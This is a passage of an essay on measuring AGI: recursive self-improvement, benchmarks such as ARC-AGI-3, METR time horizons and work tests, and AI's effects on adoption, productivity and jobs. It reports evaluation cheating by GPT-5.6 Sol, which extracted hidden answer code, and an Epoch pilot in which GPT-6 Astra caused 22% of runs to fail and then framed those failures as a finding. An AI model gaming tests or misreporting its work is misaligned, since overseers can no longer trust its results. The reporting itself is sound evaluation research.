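An AI company can also use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy. Its staff already understand the technology, and the work needs little outside permission. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an estimate of this effect at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. On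 a simple reading, AI added about 0.8 years of progress. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

In a September 2026 note about Anthropic's own data on automation, Narayanan argued that giving AI more research tasks doesn't necessarily speed up progress, let alone cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself far more capable. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, but he thinks people will remain a bottleneck because they will still do the work between those tasks that is hard to formalise. He pointed out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and he suspects that researchers who use similar models will converge on similar ideas. METR's estimate is some evidence that Anthropic has not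 suffered such a slowdown, at least as measured by benchmarks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that even very rapid progress inside a laboratory would run into limits outside it. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan cites clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. He distinguishes self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argues that none of these implies any of the others. A self-improving system can easily measure its speed and cost, so it might become much faster and cheaper to run without becoming more creative.

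These limits are a good reason to doubt that automated research would quickly transform medicine. They are less reassuring about industries that need no long trials, or about what the company itself could do with a much more capable system. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, could bring "some discontinuities in impact", and they recommend early warning systems for it.

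Narayanan thinks that a fully closed loop, with no people involved, could end human control, and that it is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a developer uses. He therefore accepts that at least one capability threshold matters. That threshold is different from AGI, because a system could meet a definition of AGI while being far from able to improve itself, or could improve itself without meeting the definition.

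### Dangerous uses

Someone who uses AI to help make a biological weapon does not need anyone else to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse by changing the model, because harm often depends on context that the model lacks. For example, a model can write a persuasive email without any information about whether it will be used for marketing or for stealing passwords. They would rely mainly on email filters, browser protections, and checks on people who try to acquire the materials for a biological weapon. AI can strengthen these defences too. Google, for instance, has used language models to help find security flaws in open-source software.

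But defences also have to spread. If hospitals and water companies adopt them as slowly as factories reorganised around electricity, an attacker who starts using AI on the day of its release could have an advantage for years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion, then knowing in advance when AI will become capable of serious harm would be very useful.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

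An AI system could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, teach the staff to use it and suggest better ways of organising their work. Suppose that adoption in some industry would otherwise take 20 years, with 8 to develop products and train people and 12 to reorganise firms and change laws. If AI made product development and training ten times faster but didn't speed up the rest, adoption would still take 12.8 years. To bring the total down to two or three years, AI would also have to speed up reorganisation and lawmaking.

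Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better technology can do this. In their guide, they point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. They also describe OpenAI sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests that in 2025 even AI developers needed people to get AI adopted. Later systems may need less help, but they will not necessarily make a legislature or a professional body decide any faster.

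### What the argument proves

If the argument is sound, crossing a capability threshold does not determine when the economic effects will arrive, so a forecast of AGI is not enough to forecast unemployment.

Thresholds can still matter even if diffusion matters more. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call capability thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient" for impact. A law firm that needs five years to reorganise has good reason to find out first whether AI can draft contracts, and a government has good reason to find out whether AI can help design a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe plans to turn their evaluation project into an early warning system for AI agents that cross such thresholds in particular fields.

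Their objection therefore applies most strongly to the idea of AGI as a single threshold that would change everything at once. By July 2026 Narayanan agreed that AGI was "already here" in one sense, because the economic potential existed and the remaining barriers were downstream of the models. He expected people to overcome those barriers over a couple of decades even if the models stopped improving, so much of the effect of 2026's AI systems might not arrive until the 2040s.

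## What benchmarks and work tests show

Narayanan's remark that AGI is "already here" in one sense assumes that models can already do a great deal of valuable work. The evidence comes from tests, and the same model can look superhuman on one test and fall below a professional standard on another. In November 2026, one leading system got a perfect score on a set of unfamiliar games, and another completed about two fifths of a set of real freelance projects as well as a professional. Neither system completed any task in a research group's trial to the standard the group expects of its staff.

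### Unfamiliar games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are very different from ordinary work. They come without instructions, so a player has to try moves, notice what changes, guess the goal from rare rewards and plan how to reach it. In one game, the player extends, retracts and rotates coloured mechanisms. Another is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize designed the games to need only very basic knowledge, and tested them on about 500 members of the public without selecting for skill at puzzles. It reports that humans can solve all of the games, though individual testers may not have solved every one.

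When the benchmark launched in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By autumn GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the one adapted to keep its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
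|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the standard harness and almost none in the adapted one, likely because the model in the standard harness keeps losing its earlier reasoning and has to rebuild it from its notes. That might also explain why Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little, since it then had no hidden reasoning to lose. The standard harness was also more expensive at every setting.

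Other developers have found equally large effects without retraining the models. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described applying the same two changes, keeping the reasoning and compressing long conversations, to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, used its own harness to raise the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%.

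The adapted harness is probably the fairer comparison with people. Someone playing a game remembers why they made their last move, and the standard harness takes that memory away from the model. The adapted settings are also general features of OpenAI's products, not aids written for these games. A more elaborate harness, PRO-LONG, lets Astra write and run code. For the maze, Astra built a route-finder, added rules for combat and patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so the PRO-LONG results, which measure a model with its tools, are not comparable with theirs.

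If a definition of AGI required 90% on these games, GPT-6 Astra would pass in one harness and fail badly in the other. The gap was still wide in November, when ARC Prize verified 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the adapted harness and 70.3% in the standard one. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness. The choice of harness can therefore also affect which company appears to be ahead.

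ARC Prize said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite end. ARC Prize's definition requires a system to learn any skill a human can, and the games sample only one kind. Game results could provide part of the learning score in a cognitive profile, but they can't show whether a system meets an economic definition. The earlier failures were more conclusive than the later success. They showed that the systems lacked human breadth, because ordinary people can learn these simple games. A system that learns them may still lack many other human abilities.

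### Exams and a combined index

Many benchmarks resemble exams, with fixed questions and answers that a program can mark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Once several models score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

The research group Epoch AI gets around this by combining results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch now also calculates the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, whose score also rounds to 169, and a 99% chance of being more capable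 than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 166.

The overall score does not show differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when Epoch put Astra at 166 overall, the model scored 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where it was three points behind Fable 5.1.

The index is useful for ranking models and tracking their progress, but it compares models only with each other. No score corresponds to a typical adult or expert, so the index cannot provide a threshold for AGI. Epoch could test people on the same benchmarks, but it would first have to decide which people, since a mathematician and a programmer would get very different scores.

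### Time horizons

METR's time horizons do have a human comparison, though it is of an unusual kind. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a logistic curve, which predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the length of the task. In simplified form:

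$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $b$ determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, so an AI system with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

The figures that 虎嗅网 reported for GPT-6, 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, are enough to work out the rest of the curve, with $b$ at about 0.6:

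| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and real success rates may not follow the curve so far from the middle. The curve is also fairly flat for longer tasks: the predicted success rate is still one in three for tasks that would take a person a 40-hour week.

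The right success rate depends on how easily someone can check the result. If a test program can tell at once whether code works, a developer can run a system with a 50% success rate four times and get at least one working version 94% of the time, provided the attempts are independent. A 50% horizon is then quite informative. It is less informative for a law firm using an AI contract drafter, because a lawyer would have to read all four drafts closely to find a good one.

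In METR's original study, which emptysqua.re reviews, the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to nearly two hours for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR estimates that it has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. The 80% horizon must double 3.4 times to go from 70 minutes to 12 hours. If it grows as fast as the 50% horizon, that will take about two years at the older rate, or a little over 14 months at the newer one.

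These estimates have become less certain as the models have improved. The people METR timed in the original study had at most eight hours, and in January 2026 METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, with estimates for the rest. A 12-hour horizon therefore falls where METR has the least human data. The best models also fail few of the tasks, which leaves little data to determine the curve's position. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the fitting had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

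Cheating also makes capabilities harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored these runs. Counting them as failures probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for cheating rather than for the skill being tested. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

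Requiring an AI system to succeed 80% or 99% of the time may hold it to a higher standard than the human experts met. METR's human testers sometimes gave up, answered wrongly or ran out of time, and METR set the length of each task by averaging the times of successful attempts only.

A long time horizon is evidence that a system meets the "highly autonomous" part of the charter's definition, because the system has to work through a task without help. But METR's suite consists of software tasks, so even a one-month horizon would not show that a system is general.

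### Office tasks marked by experts

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of work. Experts from many industries wrote the tasks, and then other experts and several AI models did them. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, a third group of experts spent about an hour on each question, comparing the results without knowing which came from AI. In the 2025 results, the human experts won narrowly, though the margin varied greatly between industries. The models usually lost because they formatted the work badly or did not follow the instructions exactly, and less often because they made factual errors.

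One Useful Thing expected the next generation of models to beat the experts on average. But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. This is unfortunate because GDPval is closer to the charter's "most economically valuable work" than the ARC games are.

Winning half of its comparisons with experts does not by itself show that an AI system is Competent AGI, which the Levels of AGI framework defines by the median performance of skilled adults, because very different systems can have the same win rate. Two contract drafters that no law firm would treat as equal could each win about half the time: one that always matches the median lawyer, and one that beats every lawyer on half the briefs and produces nonsense on the rest.

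GDPval also tests tasks one at a time. One Useful Thing gives the example of a professor, whose job includes teaching, research, writing and annual reports. A system could do each of these well when given complete instructions and still be unable to decide which to do on a given day.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven and that a test should concentrate on the fields where the best models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November, although it did badly at software engineering.

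That method is sensible for comparing expensive models, but it would be a poor test of the charter's definition, which covers the majority of valuable work, including work that a cheaper model could do.

### Freelance projects

GDPval's tasks are realistic, but nobody needed the results. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often an AI agent's version is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

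According to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the index has 240 projects in 23 fields. In the early results, 45.6% of the agents' failures were work below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed files. GPT-5 succeeded at only 1.7% of the projects, although it had scored 57% on the ten-domain cognitive profile. In 2025, that score was therefore a very poor guide to progress towards replacing workers.

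The score rose to 41.3% in 13 months, so the early result is a poor guide to current ability. The index can support an economic definition based on ability, at least for the kind of work it tests. By that definition, Fable 5.2 still falls short of "most", even for freelance projects done on a computer. The index is also a better measure than a cognitive profile of whether a client would accept the work. But a freelance project usually has a brief, a price and an end, while an employee has to work out what needs doing and deal with the consequences.

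### Tasks from one organisation

Epoch AI has tried to test something closer to employment. In a trial it published in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do parts of his job, and they failed at all of them. The group then built a larger test from its regular work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

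In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean 65% of the work is automated, because the models tended to meet the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow.

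In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. None met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research, the models reused existing ideas, accepted their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

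A 17-point gap between models with equal index scores suggests that a general score only weakly predicts how well a model will do a particular job. The gap is not conclusive evidence, because a small set of tasks can easily favour one model.

The finding that models passed none of the tasks also needs careful interpretation. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Had they kept it, the leading model would probably have passed one task out of twelve. They also point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised all the work if a person had submitted it, but managers often revise a new employee's first draft. A fairer comparison would give the models the same feedback and a second attempt.

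Even so, this is some of the best evidence on whether AI could replace a particular worker, because it uses the employer's own standard. It can support a claim about research jobs at Epoch, but a claim about most economically valuable work would need similar tests in hundreds of occupations.

### Why scores fall as tests get closer to work

One model's results make the pattern easier to see. The percentages below count different things, so only the broad differences mean much.

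| Test | What the score counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Mathematics problems solved | 98% |
| Slay the Spire, base difficulty | Games won | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Performance at operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Epoch's work tasks | Requirements met | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects at least as good as a professional's | About 21% |
| Slay the Spire, highest difficulty | Games won | 17% |
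| Epoch's work tasks | Tasks done to the staff standard | 0% |

Part of the fall comes from the scoring rule. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time. It will meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 82% per requirement, it will do so about once in 53 attempts, and at 97%, more than half the time. Real failures tend to occur together, so the true figures are less extreme. But the calculation shows how a model can improve steadily for years while completing almost no tasks, then start passing many within a short time. This may partly explain the jump in the Remote Labor Index.

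Models also do better when the goal is clear. Exam questions come with a defined goal, whereas someone designing an experiment has to decide what is worth finding out. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on tasks that required broader judgement.

Tasks with checkable answers are also easier to train for, because developers can have a program mark millions of a model's attempts. The model can often use such a program to check its own work. No program can test whether a chart is clear or a research idea is worth pursuing, and a model that rates its own weak draft above a better human one will not find its mistakes by rereading.

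The card game Slay the Spire helps separate these causes from task length. The goal is clear, and the game itself determines whether the player has won. Yet at the highest difficulty, where a player has to make a long series of good decisions, Mantell and Stewart report that Astra wins 17% of the time and top human players an estimated 85%. So a clear goal and a checkable result are not enough when a task is long and leaves little room for error.

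Exams are also easier because their formats are familiar. Multiple-choice questions look much the same in every subject, while each freelance client wants particular files and each organisation has its own style. The malformed files in the Remote Labor Index and the formatting errors in GDPval are consistent with this. Difficulty with unfamiliar formats is probably one of the easier weaknesses to fix, since developers can train models on more formats.

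Finally, a model may have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, in training, which is called contamination. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the reasoning of frontier models was still fundamentally limited by what their training covered. Astra's later success at unfamiliar games is good evidence that this limit has loosened. Slay the Spire is almost ten years old, so Epoch checked for contamination by also testing models on a sequel released in 2026. Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's highest difficulty, which is easier than the original's, so its skill was not just memory of the old game. It was still far behind top players, who win about 95%.

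Benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do, depending on how their tasks are chosen. Exam-style benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can mark, which makes AI look more capable than it is at work. Test designers also tend to look for tasks that current models fail and to drop those that models pass, as Epoch did with its chart. This makes AI look less capable than it is, because the list will always consist of things AI cannot do. To find out whether AI can do most of some kind of work, testers have to draw the tasks from that work and keep them on the list after a model has passed them.

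## What use in the economy shows

Whether AI meets an impact definition depends on what happens once people use it, so test results can't show this. People often mix together four kinds of evidence about use: how many people use AI, how much of their work they use it for, how much money customers and investors spend on it, and how much it has changed output and jobs. By late 2026, the number of users and the amount of spending were very large, while the share of work done with AI and its effect on output and jobs were still modest.

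### Users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September. A month later, Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Adding these totals would double-count the many people who use both products. The weekly and monthly figures also aren't directly comparable, because someone who opened Gemini only once in October counts as a monthly user.

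Generative AI has been adopted quickly by historical standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, puts population-level adoption at close to 53% within three years of its mass-market introduction. Personal computers and the internet spread more slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a computer cost far more.

Estimates of AI adoption by businesses vary widely. The AI Index puts adoption by organisations at 88%, according to Boran (2026). American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports 69%, from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) used Census Bureau data and found that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025.

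Firm size probably explains part of the gap. Suppose that 90 firms have 5 employees each, 10 firms have 500 each, and only the large firms use AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 92% of the workers. A survey that mostly reaches large companies will find much higher adoption than one that counts every firm equally. The surveys may also differ in whether they count a firm as using AI when a few of its employees use a chatbot.

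### What people use it for

Most ChatGPT users don't pay for it. When it had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported a little over 50 million subscribers, or about one user in 18. ChatGPT Work and Codex, which OpenAI built for longer pieces of work, had over 35 million weekly users in September, about 3% of a total that had passed 1.2 billion, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026).

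In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of US workers how they used generative AI in their jobs. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion from a survey of US executives.

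Anthropic's Economic Index gives more detail on the work because it draws on records of what people do with Claude. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) used an automatic classifier to label the main output of each conversation in its chat product and in Cowork, its tool for office tasks. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Personal conversations made up about 35% of the total on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average.

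Coding was still the largest use in the previous edition, at 35%, according to The Decoder. But use was spreading out, as the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai traffic in three months.

How much people delegate to Claude depends on the product they use. Anthropic rates Claude's autonomy in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its coding agent, than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of this difference arises because people delegate more on the same tasks. For example, writing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The difference persists when Anthropic compares conversations that used the same model, so Claude Code users' choice of stronger models doesn't fully explain it.

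Anthropic also classifies sessions as automation or augmentation. Its "automation" includes both giving Claude an instruction, such as "translate this document", and asking for an edit and then requesting changes, so someone who reads and corrects every draft can count as automating the task. Claude is doing more of the better-paid kinds of work, but people are staying involved. They take 1.53 times as many turns in that work as in the worst-paid kinds, and Claude also writes more per turn.

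The Index is seriously limited as a guide to the whole economy because Claude's users are unusual and chat records seldom reveal a user's job. About 30% of respondents to Anthropic's linked survey work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Bick and colleagues find that measures based on chat records assign too many chats to generic activities that many occupations share. For example, a request to improve an email could come from a lawyer, a nurse or a plumber.

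### Money

Revenue is better evidence than user numbers that customers find AI valuable, because customers who don't can stop paying. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Google Cloud's revenue for the same quarter at $30.7 billion, up 103%, though this includes ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

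These numbers are huge for a company but small for an economy. At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, equivalent to about 0.2% of US GDP, and some of that money comes from abroad. Revenue can understate AI's importance, because customers may gain much more than they pay, or overstate it, because some customers are still experimenting and may not renew.

Investment is much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, finds that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time. This spending is evidence of what investors expect AI to do rather than what it has done.

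### Data centres and GDP

Building data centres affects GDP well before AI makes anyone more productive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman tried to measure this effect separately. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual US economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had followed its earlier trend.

By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports don't add to GDP. Interest rates in the model also rise with the extra demand, which discourages other investment. The stock market boom has made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total effect on GDP to about 0.6%. Unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower as a result.

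A year earlier, Furman had estimated a much larger effect. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his calculation that US growth would have been only 0.1% at an annual rate without data centres and information processing technology. The two results are compatible because the 2025 calculation removed the investment from GDP without adding back the imports it required. It also left out any other activity that might have replaced the investment. S&P Global estimated that such investment made GDP about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025, but it counted software and research spending above trend as well as data centres.

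None of these estimates is evidence that AI does useful work. Building a data center adds the same amount to GDP whether or not the models it later runs are useful. Furman left productivity gains out of his simulation. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### Productivity

US labour productivity has recently grown at about 2.5% a year, which some people attribute to AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff members Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They think AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small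 so far.

Company executives are more positive about AI's effect on productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives report gains and expect larger ones, but that measured gains lag behind perceived ones.

People's perceptions are an unreliable guide to how much time AI saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR ran a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. AI increased their working time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed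 it had saved them 20%.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers kept tasks out of the experiment that they were unwilling to do without AI. Both trials predate the models of late 2026.

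AI helped more in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents who had it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced agents gained the most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

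Large gains on particular tasks can produce small gains overall. A worker who saves 15% of her time on tasks that fill a fifth of her week saves only 3% of the week. Her employer may gain even less if she spends the saved time waiting for a colleague's approval.

This is partly why economists disagree about AI's future economic gains. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts the views of Daron Acemoglu and Erik Brynjolfsson. Acemoglu examined the tasks AI models were designed to perform and found it hard to foresee very large gains, while Brynjolfsson sees the potential for massive ones. Acemoglu made his argument in 2024, when models could do far fewer tasks. Newer models weaken his premise about which tasks AI can do, but not his point that the economy-wide gain depends on those tasks' share of all work.

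### Jobs

Call centres are a good place to look for effects on employment, because AI is clearly useful there and companies can measure the results. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment had grown for more than a decade before peaking in December 2023, and was now 5.3% below that peak. The fall began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

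If every agent became 15% more productive and the number of calls stayed the same, companies would need 13% fewer agents. The actual fall is less than half that, and it hasn't happened everywhere. The Straits Times reported in November that Philippine contact centres and related businesses had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association. Some work may have moved there from more expensive countries.

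The most disputed evidence is about young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. The fall was greatest in occupations where people used AI to automate work, which the researchers identified partly with Anthropic's Economic Index.

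Another possible explanation for the fall is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm, and the fall remained. That rules out a general cut in a firm's hiring as the explanation, but firms may still have cut back on junior programmers in particular because training them had become less affordable.

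Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found much smaller effects in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no effect on earnings or hours in any of them. Workers saved about 3% of their time on average. The data end in 2024, and it can become harder to get a job even while the earnings and hours of people who already have one stay the same.

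Evidence from 2026 fits this explanation. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), which uses New York Fed surveys of businesses in the region, also finds few layoffs. Carollo and colleagues also find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, though the overall effects are small and mixed.

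Anthropic's experience may be an early indication of what happens when a company uses AI heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The company was producing more code per person and processing more contracts, and a smaller share of its technical hires were junior. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Other firms may not get the same results, because an AI company has unusual staff and a strong incentive to make its own product work.

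### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers an explanation for why the early productivity gains from a general-purpose technology look small. The training and reorganisation that the technology requires have lasting value, as a new factory does, but statisticians mostly don't count them as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are doing this work, and too high later because firms benefit from assets that the statistics never recorded.

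Suppose a law firm's 100 staff draft 1,000 contracts a year. The next year, 10 of them reorganise the firm's work around AI while the other 90 draft 900 contracts. In the third year, all 100 draft again and produce 1,200.

| Year | Contracts | Contracts per employee | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10 | |
| Reorganisation | 900 | 9 | −10% |
| Afterwards | 1,200 | 12 | +33% |

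In the second year, a tenth of the staff were making the firm better organised, and the statistics left that work out. The fall that year therefore doesn't mean the staff got worse at their jobs. The gain in the third year is partly a return on the earlier work. On a graph, the fall and the larger rise that follows form a J.

The theory fits some of the evidence. The companies Anthropic interviewed often got the most value from reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. The theory also fits the slow electrification of American factories, which lasted from the 1890s to the 1940s, according to Rinehart's (2026) testimony to a US Senate committee.

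However, a technology that will never pay off would also have high costs and small benefits at first. The J-curve can explain why gains are delayed, but the delay is not evidence that large gains are coming. Economists could test the theory by comparing firms that reorganised early with similar firms that only bought AI subscriptions. If AI is on a J-curve, the reorganised firms should fall behind at first and then clearly overtake the others.

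### What use can reveal about capability

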